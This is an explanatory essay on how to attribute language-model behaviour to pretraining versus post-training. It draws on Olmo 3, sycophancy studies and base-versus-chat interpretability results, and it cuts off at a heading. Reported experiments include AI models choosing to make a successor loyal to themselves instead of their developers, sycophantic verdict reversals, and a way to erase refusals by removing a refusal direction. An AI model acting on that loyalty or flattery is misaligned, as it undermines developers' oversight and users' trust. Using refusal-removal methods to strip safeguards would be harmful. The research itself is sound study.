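# Attributing Behaviour to Base and Post-Trained Language Models

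## Base models, post-training and the problem of attribution

A common claim about language models is that they are sycophantic, meaning that they tend to tell users what those users seem to want to hear. A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and can generate new text from them. The claim could describe a base model, which its developer has trained only to predict text, or a post-trained model, which is a base model trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It could also be a generalisation about every assistant on sale, whatever the reason they share the trait.

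One of these readings can be true while another is false. A base model might show little of the behaviour while every assistant built from it shows a lot, because several developers collected ratings from people who enjoy agreement. Attribution means deciding which reading the evidence supports, and it has practical consequences. If the cause is one company's rating data, that company can change the data, but if the cause is ordinary human writing, any model trained on such writing may show the behaviour.

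### A distribution over continuations

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, a model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole continuation y after a prompt x is the product of these single steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

To generate text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the prompt and repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers, each with its own probability, and a claim about a model's behaviour is a claim about these probabilities under some set of prompts. Training changes the distribution by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from one point in training.

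### From raw text to a base model

Pretraining is the longest stage. At each position in a huge body of text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. The loss doesn't measure helpfulness or honesty, so pretraining favours them only where they make text more predictable. The resulting model can still be very capable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the next line of a worked multiplication requires a method for multiplying, and that continuing a story requires some representation of what its characters want.

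Companies that sell assistants do not publish their exact training pipelines, so the example here is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers released the data, code and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Their pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which about 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. The rest come from mathematics pages, scientific papers and encyclopedias. The smaller model trained on the whole mix once, while the team stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion tokens.

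Even at this stage, developers choose what counts as good text. The Olmo team scored web pages with a classifier and repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The examples of good text they gave the classifier included chatbot conversations. A base model therefore models the text its developer selected, which is not quite the same as human writing.

Midtraining continues with the same loss on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. For Olmo 3 this was a mix of 100 billion tokens, of which roughly 6% was instruction data (requests paired with responses), 8% was thinking traces (written-out reasoning produced by other models) and 19% was synthetic mathematics. Though the stage was short, the 7-billion-parameter model's combined mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8, and its code score from 19.8 to 31.9. Ettinger and colleagues compared an intermediate mix with and without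 the instruction data and thinking traces, holding the number of tokens constant. The model trained on the mix that included them did better on every group of base-model benchmarks. A last stretch of training on 50 or 100 billion tokens then let the models handle longer texts.

The resulting model, Olmo 3 Base, counts as a base model because it was trained only to predict text, but that text included more than 14 billion tokens of instructions, responses and reasoning, added late in training. A behaviour in the model could come from the web or from this later data. Investigators can use the pretraining checkpoint, which the team also released, to tell which.

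### What post-training adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. The developer gathers prompts, pairs each with a response worth imitating, and trains the model to predict those responses. After this training, the likely continuation of a question is an answer. People wrote the responses for early assistants, but models now generate many of them. In Olmo 3's reasoning line, called Think, most of the roughly 2.3 million examples use responses from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The set also includes 290 prompts about Olmo's identity, and the team removed responses that mentioned other developers. If an Olmo model names its developer correctly, SFT is the obvious place to look for the reason.

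Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters choose between responses, the developer fits a reward model that predicts their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model directly on the pairs with a simple loss, without reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 uses DPO, and for its Think line, a large model (Qwen3 32B) supplied the better response in each pair and a very small one (Qwen3 0.6B) supplied the worse.

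In one experiment from that stage, the Olmo team started with a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model that had an average benchmark score of 70.3. More SFT on the better responses alone lowered the average to 64.5, while using DPO to favour the same responses over the worse ones raised it to 72.9. The effect of the data depended on the training method, so a behaviour attributed to a dataset under one method cannot be assumed to appear under another without a test.

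Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program, which might compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run code against test cases. The model generates a group of answers to one prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and two answers out of eight are correct. The average is 0.25, so the correct answers get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all eight score the same, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Olmo 3 applies this method to mathematics, code and precise instructions, and also to general chat, where another language model acts as judge, so the reward in this stage is only partly verifiable, strictly speaking.

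Olmo 3 combines these methods into three lines:

| Line | Starting point | SFT | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | Olmo 3 Base | about 2.3 million examples with reasoning traces | 200,000 pairs | about 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | Think's SFT checkpoint | about 2.2 million examples, without traces and with tool use | about 260,000 pairs | about 172,000 prompts |
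| RL-Zero | Olmo 3 Base | none | none | separate runs for mathematics, code, instructions and chat, and one mixed run |

This layout is useful for attribution because the lines share an ancestor. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used 13 of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints to follow one property of the outputs from the base model through each stage. A trait that appears in Think and Instruct but not in RL-Zero points towards SFT or preference training. However, Instruct begins from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the two are not independent, and a trait that they share may have entered only once.

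### The same request before and after

The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) shows the difference between base and post-trained models on a small scale. Given the prompt "List three causes of World War I.", the base version of Mistral's Ministral-3-8B continued it as a page from a homework-help site, with user names, ID numbers, timestamps and a heading for one answer. The output shown contains no causes of the war. This is a reasonable prediction, since bare questions like this often appear on such pages. The post-trained version treats a prompt as a request, and its replies included unrequested headings, bold type and numbered lists.

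The two models received differently formatted input, although the page presents the training stage as the only difference between them. According to its notes on method, the makers sent the base model plain text and sent the post-trained model the same words inside a chat template. A chat template is a fixed format that turns a conversation into a single string, with markers showing where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. Chat software adds the template out of the user's sight and ends the string just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then continues the text, as any language model does, but the text is now a dialogue in which the assistant's answer comes next.

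Part of the change in behaviour can therefore come from the format. Marks and colleagues note that a base model works as a rudimentary assistant when the prompt looks like a conversation between a user and an assistant. They cite a 2021 prompt by Askell and colleagues that opened with fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant. Developers then use post-training to refine the Assistant persona, the character whose turns the model writes.

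Templates can also disturb a model that has not learned them. The Olmo team tried putting the special marker tokens into midtraining data, and the models then emitted those markers in their output. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the stray markers broke automatic answer extraction. The score was 46.02 when ordinary words replaced the markers. The team left the template out of midtraining and separated messages with blank lines. Olmo 3 Base was therefore trained on many conversations, but not in the format that its post-trained versions use.

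Post-training can still change a model's behaviour substantially. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) compared GPT-3 with versions of the same architecture that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human data. Raters preferred the outputs of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a prompt with worked examples to help it follow instructions.

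### How a reward reshapes existing probabilities

For one common form of post-training, mathematics gives an exact account of how the old distribution and the new training combine. Classical RLHF does not maximise reward alone. It maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

average reward − β × KL(new, reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new model, of ln(new probability / reference probability). The number β sets the price of moving. If the reference is the base model, the best possible solution is

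new probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of the products over all answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The result is older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the same form through statistical physics and earlier reinforcement learning, and remarks that researchers on language models largely rediscovered it.

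Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The base model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. The reward is 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 0.5.

- A: 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.7
- B: 0.3 × exp(2) ≈ 2.217
- Z ≈ 2.917, so A ends at about 0.24 and B at about 0.76

The solution does not put all the probability on B because the added penalty would outweigh the added reward. Full probability on B would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.60, for a net score of 0.40. The mixture of 0.24 and 0.76 has a lower reward, 0.76, but a penalty of only about 0.22, for a net score of 0.54. Leaving the base model unchanged would give a net score of 0.30.

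Someone who saw only the finished model might credit the reward for its usual answer, B, but the base model's probabilities matter too. If the base model had given B a probability of 0.01, the same reward at the same β would have raised it only to about 0.07, and the finished model would nearly always answer A. The formula gives no general way to divide the credit between the reward and the base model, but it does set some limits. An answer to which the base model assigns zero probability stays at zero, whatever its reward. Two answers with equal rewards keep the same probability ratio, so any preference between them in the finished model comes from the base model.

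In practice, the reference is usually the SFT model rather than the raw base model, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). In that case, "base probability" in the formula means the probability after SFT, and the finished model also inherits whatever SFT added. The formula describes an ideal optimum that training algorithms only approximate. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO is derived by rearranging the same formula to express the reward in terms of the two models' probabilities, so the penalty enters through the reference model rather than as a separate term.

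The formula does not apply when training drops the KL penalty, as some current training does. For Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, Ettinger and colleagues removed the penalty to allow larger changes to the model. They called this common practice and reported that it caused neither instability nor over-optimisation. Without the penalty, no fixed β determines where training should settle, and the outcome depends heavily on how long the developer continues. The team trained the 32-billion-parameter Think model for 750 steps and later extended the run to 2,300. Its score on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Performance was still rising when they stopped for lack of computing power.

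An investigator has to measure the behaviour in the checkpoints before and after a stage like this, because nobody can work backwards from the finished model to the probabilities it started with. This is possible with Olmo 3 but not with Qwen 3 32B, a close competitor, because its developer never released the base model.

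## What it can mean for a behaviour to be inherent

Comparing checkpoints from before and after a training stage can show that the stage changed a behaviour. It cannot settle whether the behaviour is inherent to language models, because people use the word "inherent" for at least six different properties. Each has its own test:

| Meaning of "inherent" | Test |
|---|---|
| Found in every language model | Measure models that differ in architecture, data, size and developer. One clear exception refutes the claim. |
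| Present in the base model | Measure the base model, with prompts in a format that it can continue sensibly. |
| Implied by the text-prediction objective | Derive the behaviour from the loss and stated assumptions about the text. If models with the same objective but different text behave differently, the objective alone does not imply the behaviour. |
| Latent in the base model | Find out how little prompting or training reliably brings the behaviour out. |
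| Persistent under further training | Take models that differ in the behaviour, give them identical further training, and see whether the difference survives. |
| Produced by every developer's usual pipeline | Measure finished models from many developers, each trained in that developer's usual way. |

### Passing one test and failing another

Sycophancy can be present in a base model without being implied by the objective. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracked it across 741 checkpoints from the training of 30 models. In each trial, a user described something they had done and asked whether it was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark.

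Disagreement raised the average probability of a reversal by 54 percentage points in the base version of Olmo 3 7B. In the base version of Apertus 8B, another open model, the increase was only 10 points, though it grew to 27 after SFT. Both base models learned by predicting text, so that objective cannot by itself explain the gap, and the choice of text is a likelier cause. In Olmo 3, the effect rose from 24 to 59 points within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when instruction data was added to the training text.

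Whether a behaviour is inherent also depends on how finely one describes it. Huang and Cai tried to predict which questions each released model gave way on under pressure, using other checkpoints and allowing for how those checkpoints answered without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, a post-trained version of Llama 3.1, the model's own preference-stage checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. A different post-trained model from the same base removed only 19%. Across the six released models, the base model never removed more than 15%. Base models often had the general tendency to give way, but they were little help in predicting which questions a particular assistant would give way on.

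Other behaviours are typical of finished assistants even though their base models lack them. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict what people do in psychology experiments, with a score based on the probability a model gave to each person's actual response. The dataset holds about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. In the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average loss was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small but consistent across three developers.

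The loss of human-likeness is therefore a good candidate for an effect of the usual pipelines, though post-training does not necessarily cause it. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset. On new tasks, Centaur predicted people's responses better than its base model did, by 0.28 standard deviations.

A trait present in the base model may or may not persist. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared 6.9-billion-parameter base models whose training text differed only in its content about AI systems. Each test question offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as making a successor model loyal to the assistant's own values instead of its developers' goals. The base model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents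 about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the training text, cut the rate to 9%. Adding a similar amount about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%.

All the models then received the same SFT and DPO. When the prompt also asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. That difference persisted, but the increase from documents about badly behaved AI disappeared, and the model trained on them ended up with a lower rate than the ordinary one. Random choice would give a rate of 50%, so the gap between 45% and 51% may reflect only weak initial tendencies, while 9% is much too low to be chance.

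Testing whether a behaviour is latent is harder, because enough prompting or training can bring out almost anything. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when given access to the model's weights. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, so prompting and light training can be compared on one scale. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. The true minimum cannot be computed, so each working program gives only an upper limit. The paper also acknowledges that there is no principled cut-off between short and long programs, and it reports the full trade-off between length and performance.

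This measure suits skills better than tendencies. Equally short prompts can lead a base model to write like a flatterer or like a bully, because the training text contains both. By this measure, both behaviours are latent in the base model. An investigator who knows this can conclude that the model is able to produce flattery, but not how often it will do so when nobody has asked for it.

No survey can prove that every language model shares a behaviour. The closest evidence concerns simple regularities in word prediction. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 pretraining checkpoints, covering three architectures, two training datasets and sizes from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. As training went on, every model's predictions came to follow the statistics of longer and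 longer word sequences. Three quantities explained up to 98% of the variation in word-level behaviour: how common a word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how close it is in meaning to the context. Base models could all share a regularity of this kind and still differ widely in sycophancy.

A claim that a behaviour results from the training objective needs a derivation, such as the proof that base models err, as well as a survey of models. Without the derivation, a behaviour found in every model tested might still come from text that all the developers happened to use.

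### The argument from post-training

People often reason from a comparison of two checkpoints to a conclusion about language models in general. Written out, the argument runs:

1. The base model rarely shows the behaviour, and the post-trained model often does.
2. Only post-training separates the two models, so post-training caused the change.
3. A behaviour that post-training caused is not inherent to language models.
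4. Therefore, the behaviour is not inherent to language models.

The causal step can fail because of ordinary flaws in the experiment. In the University of New Mexico's comparison, for instance, the two models also received differently formatted input. Even if the experiment is sound, the conclusion depends on what "inherent" means in the third line.

Suppose a behaviour is measured to be rare in the base model, and someone argues that it is therefore not inherent. The argument works if "inherent" means "present in the base model". It also works if the word means "frequent in every language model", since the base model is an exception. It fails if "inherent" means "latent in the base model", because post-training may have brought out something that a short prompt would also have brought out. It also fails if the word means "produced by every developer's usual pipeline", because a behaviour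 can come entirely from post-training and still appear in every assistant on the market. The argument doesn't establish whether the behaviour would persist through further training either, since a behaviour that entered during SFT might survive all the training that follows.

A more general objection is that the base model is also the product of chosen data and training. Before pretraining, a model's weights are random and its output is noise, so there is no untrained language model whose natural behaviour an investigator could observe. If a behaviour cannot be inherent when a developer's training choices caused it, then no language model behaviour is inherent, including the behaviour of base models.

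The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this objection. Adding a small amount of synthetic documents to the pretraining text lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on the main set of questions, and from 40% to 6% on a separate set that the documents did not cover. Filtering out most discussion of AI, without adding anything, lowered the rate on the main set to 31%. Adding the documents only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training, produced most of the benefit. A developer could therefore change this behaviour substantially and still release the result as a base model.

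A defender of the argument can reply that pretraining is more widely shared than post-training. Most developers train on large collections of web text, whereas each has its own raters, example responses and rules for the assistant. On this view, behaviours from pretraining are inherent because they come from something nearly all language models share. The common phases that Michaelov and colleagues found give this reply some support, although they concern word statistics. The support is weaker for sycophancy. Huang and Cai found sycophancy at the first measured pretraining checkpoint of K2-Horizon 3.7B, but in Apertus it stayed low until SFT.

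Much of post-training is now shared too. Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on conversations that the Olmo team had assembled for Olmo 3 Instruct. The Olmo team had used other developers' models to generate most of the example responses for Olmo 3 Think. The cross-tuning experiment in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), which traced patterns of cognitive bias mainly to the base model, also used versions of both Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned on the same two public datasets. These examples all come from open models, and nobody outside the companies that sell assistants knows how much those companies' data overlap.

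Appealing to what models share also replaces the question of where a behaviour came from with the question of how common it is. Investigators can measure this directly, and behaviours that come from pretraining need not be the more common ones. The loss of human-likeness comes from post-training and appears in all three families that Binz and colleagues tested, while a strong tendency to give way under disagreement was already present in some base models and nearly absent from others. The argument from post-training is therefore good evidence about the base model, but a claim about assistants in general requires a survey of assistants.

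### The same problem with "innate"

Biologists and psychologists have had similar trouble with the word "innate". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009, substantially revised 2022) lists six meanings that the biologist Patrick Bateson identified in 1991. Calling a trait innate can mean that it is present at birth, that a genetic difference causes a difference in behaviour, that it is an evolutionary adaptation, that it doesn't change during development, that all members of a species share it, or that the animal did not learn it. Some of these have rough counterparts for language models. "Present at birth" resembles "present in the base model", and "shared by all members of a species" resembles "found in every language model".

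Bateson objected that the ambiguity leads to bad inferences. A researcher shows that a trait is present at birth, calls it innate, and assumes that the environment cannot change it. Bateson's work on young birds, which learn early in life to recognise a parent, showed that traits that appear early are often highly sensitive to particular experiences. The equivalent mistake with a language model is to find a behaviour in the base model and conclude that post-training cannot remove it. The extra misaligned choices in the experiment by Tice and colleagues are a counterexample.

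Mameli and Bateson later examined a longer list of candidate definitions in *Innateness and the sciences*, 26 by the encyclopedia's count. They rejected some because no trait fits them, such as "genetically determined" in the strict sense, and others because every trait does, such as "genetically influenced". Philosophers still disagree about whether the eight remaining properties tend to occur together, which is an empirical question.

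In *What is Innateness?*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths (2001) concluded that the concept of innateness is beyond repair. He traced it to the everyday assumption that each species has a hidden essence that explains what its members are like. He expected attempts at a better definition to fail, so he recommended new, neutral terms for the separate ideas the concept covers. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* treats the concept as sound because scientists continue to use it.

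Experiments on how people use the word "innate" support Griffiths's advice. According to the encyclopedia's entry on innate and acquired characteristics, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave scientists and laypeople the same descriptions of birdsong. Scientists were as ready as laypeople to call a song innate if it was typical of the species, fixed in development, or useful to the bird. Participants answered more systematically when they could see how the descriptions differed and had to justify their answers. The sample of scientists was small, but the result suggests that expertise alone does not stop people from switching between meanings of the word. Researchers studying language models can easily use neutral terms instead, such as "present in the base model" and "persistent under this post-training", which describe what they have measured.

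### Why a behaviour may have no shares to divide

The question of how much of a behaviour comes from the base model and how much from post-training does not always have an answer. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the general problem by comparing two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd.

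In an invented example, two base models, A and B, each go through two kinds of tuning, X and Y. The numbers are the percentage of test prompts on which each resulting model shows some behaviour.

| Invented data | Tuning X | Tuning Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Base B | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The averages for the two bases are equal, and so are the averages for the two tunings. Analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for dividing up differences between groups, describes each result as a sum of the overall average, an effect of the base, an effect of the tuning, and an interaction, which is whatever the separate effects leave unexplained. For base A with tuning Y, this gives

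50 = 30 + 0 + 0 + 20

Neither the base nor the tuning has any average effect, yet changing either one changes the behaviour a great deal. Starting from base A with tuning Y, switching to tuning X or to base B lowers the rate by 40 points. Together these drops total 80 points, more than the original 50%, so they can't be read as the share of the behaviour that each factor caused. An investigator can still say exactly what will happen to a given base under a given tuning, which is what a developer would need to know.

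Lewontin used the term "norm of reaction" for a table or graph of this kind, which records the outcome for each combination of genotype (an organism's genetic make-up) and environment. He argued that scientists should study the norm of reaction directly, because the results of an analysis of variance depend on how common each combination is. In the invented example, if nine out of ten models under each tuning come from base A, the average is 14% under tuning X and 46% under tuning Y. Tuning now appears to have a large effect, although each combination behaves as before. If developers instead release only A with Y and B with X, both released models show the behaviour 50% of the time, and a survey would suggest that neither the base nor the tuning matters.

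A survey of models from a single base has a related defect. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that every trait has a heritability of zero in a population of clones, because heritability measures how much of the variation between individuals is associated with genetic differences, and clones have no genetic differences. Likewise, all differences among models built from one base must arise after the base model was finished, even differences in behaviours that depend heavily on the base.

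Lewontin allowed that differences can be divided between causes in one case, when the effects simply add. Suppose base A shows the behaviour at 10% under tuning X and 30% under tuning Y, while base B shows it at 30% and 50%. Tuning Y then adds 20 points to either base, and base B adds 20 points under either tuning, so the 40-point gap between the lowest and highest results splits evenly between the two causes. Lewontin warned that researchers often assume this pattern because it is convenient. The only way to check it is to measure all four combinations of base and tuning.

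### Where the comparison with organisms fails

The table is much easier to fill in for language models than for people. Lewontin noted that nobody can measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because the same genotype cannot be tested in a variety of environments. A developer can copy a base model exactly and give each copy different post-training. Cost and access still limit such experiments, but developers can directly test a question that human geneticists must approach through statistics.

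The comparison with genes and environment is worse in other respects. An organism's genes and its environment are different kinds of thing, whereas pretraining and post-training are both training and act on the same weights. An organism's genome also stays largely the same while it develops, but post-training overwrites part of what pretraining produced, so the finished assistant does not contain an intact base model.

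Language models also have no equivalent of a species' normal environment. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Elliott Sober's proposal that a trait is innate for a genotype if it emerges across a range of environments. The proposal leaves open which range to use, but biologists can at least look to the conditions in which a species evolved. The usual post-training of a language model changes within a few years. Binz and colleagues found that the average loss of human-likeness from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5. A claim that a behaviour is typical of developers' pipelines therefore needs to include a date.

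Finally, a model has no clear point of origin. *Conceived This Way*, a defence of the concept of innateness, defines biological traits as innate to the degree that factors intrinsic to the organism at its origin cause them. A language model's origin could be its random starting weights, the end of the main pretraining stage, or the end of midtraining. If it were the random weights, almost no behaviour would be innate. The jump in Olmo 3's sycophancy would count as innate if the origin were the end of midtraining, but as acquired if it were the end of the main pretraining stage.

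## Which object is behaving: one model, two models or a character

Asking where a model originated assumes that one thing persists through its training. People disagree about what that thing is, and so about what "Claude" refers to in a sentence such as "Claude is sycophantic". The base model and the assistant may be one model at two stages, or they may be two systems, with the base model supplying the assistant's starting weights. Or the behaviour may belong to a character whose lines the language model writes, as an author would.

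The choice of object changes what counts as evidence. On the one-model view, a finding about the base model is a reason to expect the same of the assistant, and anyone who thinks post-training changed the behaviour has to show the change. On the two-model view, a finding about one model has to be tested again on the other, and every claim has to specify a checkpoint. On the character view, a claim also has to specify the character and the kind of prompt that brings it out, because the same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a cruel villain in the next.

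On all three views, post-training starts with the base model's weights and changes them. The views differ on how much of the base model's inner workings survives, and researchers can measure some of this directly.

### What carries over from the base model

As a language model reads a token, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the activations of base and post-trained models, mainly versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They began with factual knowledge, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They recorded the activations while a model read the true statement, then gave it the false one and replaced the activations at a single layer and token with the recorded ones. If this shifted the model's answer from "FALSE" towards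 "TRUE", the activations at that layer and token carried some of the relevant knowledge.

Repeating the procedure at every position produced a map of where each model stores such facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base and post-trained models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven datasets. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when transferred to the post-trained model, but the reverse transfer often failed. The post-trained model could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but it had also developed others that the base model could not use.

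The base model's representation of truthfulness was preserved even better in the post-trained assistant. For each model, Du and colleagues subtracted the average activations on false statements from the average on true ones to get a direction that separates the two. They then used the base model's direction to classify statements from the assistant's activations. On six datasets, its accuracy was within four percentage points of that of the assistant's own direction. Adding the base model's direction to the assistant's activations also flipped the assistant's true-or-false verdicts about as well as adding the assistant's own.

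Du and colleagues also investigated why base and post-trained models differ in confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which are neurons in a model's last layers that raise or lower its overall confidence without changing which token it ranks first. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so post-training must change confidence in some other way, which the study did not identify.

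Even the assistant's character has precursors in the base model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three post-trained models answer the same 240 questions while playing 275 roles. They averaged the activations for each role and found the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. The models' default responses lay close to the professional end. The team defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default assistant's average activations and those of the role-playing responses.

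Two tests suggest that the axis predates post-training. In one, the team ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B over responses that the post-trained version had written. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both models processed the same text, in which a ghost's answers already differ from a consultant's.

The other test avoids that problem by having base models generate the text. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the models describe themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often as having a religious purpose. Gemma's self-descriptions also became less extraverted and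 less neurotic, while Llama's became less open and curious. Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

These results favour the one-model view for facts and truthfulness. Someone who has found where base Llama stores a fact has good reason to look in the same place in the assistant. But two models can represent truth in the same way and still differ in how often they state it.

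### What appears only after post-training

Du and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to compute a refusal direction in the base model and another in the post-trained model, and found that the two had little in common. The post-trained model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, refused 98% of harmful test requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction left it at 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, but adding the base model's made it refuse only 8% of them.

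Even here, some continuity with the base model remained. In a version of Llama trained with SFT alone, adding the base model's direction produced refusals to 85% of harmless requests. The base model also refused 21% of harmful requests, as measured by phrases such as "I can't" near the start of a response. It could therefore already refuse before post-training, but the finished assistant refused through a largely different internal mechanism.

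In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B to estimate how much else is new in the chat model. A crosscoder is a separate small network that describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Each feature is active on only some inputs and has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. If the base direction has almost no length, the feature helps describe only the chat model.

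Of 73,728 features, 134 (about 0.2%) belonged only to the chat model. The "under 1%" that Marks and colleagues quote comes from this result. Some of these features activated on harmful requests, others on false statements by the user or instructions to rewrite a text. One activated strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?".

The figure depends on the training method and the cut-off. An older method of training crosscoders labelled 3,176 features as chat-only in the same pair of models, but about two-thirds of them turned out to be present in the base model too. On a related scale, where 0 means a feature is specific to the chat model and 1 means both models have it equally, 979 features scored below 0.4 and 2,035, still less than 3% of the dictionary, scored below 0.6. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature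 from an old one that has started responding to different inputs, so their result doesn't show that chat training created 134 concepts.

A small share of features can still have a large effect. In a further experiment, the team took the base model's activations at a middle layer, added features from the crosscoder, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the gap between the resulting predictions and those of the intact chat model. Adding the 1,588 most chat-specific features, about 2% of the dictionary, closed half the gap near the start of a response, while adding the next 1,588 closed only 6% of it. The gap was more than three times as large at the start of a response as over the whole response. Later in a response, the crosscoder missed much of the difference between the models, so changes it did not capture probably matter there.

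Many of the chat-only features were active mainly on the chat template's markers, just before the response begins. This fits with the importance of the opening words, since a response that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal. The percentage of features two models share therefore can't serve as the percentage of behaviour they share, because a model could keep 99% of its features and still begin most of its responses differently.

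Marks and colleagues found a difference in behaviour using a message in which a user offers an AI two tasks and tosses a coin to choose between them. If the coin lands heads, the AI must work out the probability of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, the AI must write a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The message stops just before the user reports the result, so the model has to supply the user's next word.

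Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model from Anthropic, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In earlier tests by Anthropic, the dice problem was among the model's most favoured tasks and the poisoning program among its least favoured. The team then paired each of five favoured tasks with each of five disfavoured ones and assigned each pair to heads and tails in both orders, which made 50 variants. The post-trained model still gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the favoured task, which rules out a simple habit of writing "heads". Its base model typically stayed near 50%.

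Developers train assistants mainly on the assistant's turns. If post-training had taught the model only how to write those turns, the user's words should have stayed the same, and a fair coin should have come up heads about half the time. Here the assistant's preference changed text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing.

In the same work, however, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a plain request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the words as part of a programming notebook and continued the file, as one would expect of a base model. Outside a conversation, then, post-trained models mostly resemble their base models, with exceptions where the content touches on what post-training taught them to favour or avoid. The two-system view is a safer default for refusal and for preferences between tasks than for factual knowledge.

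### A character that the model writes

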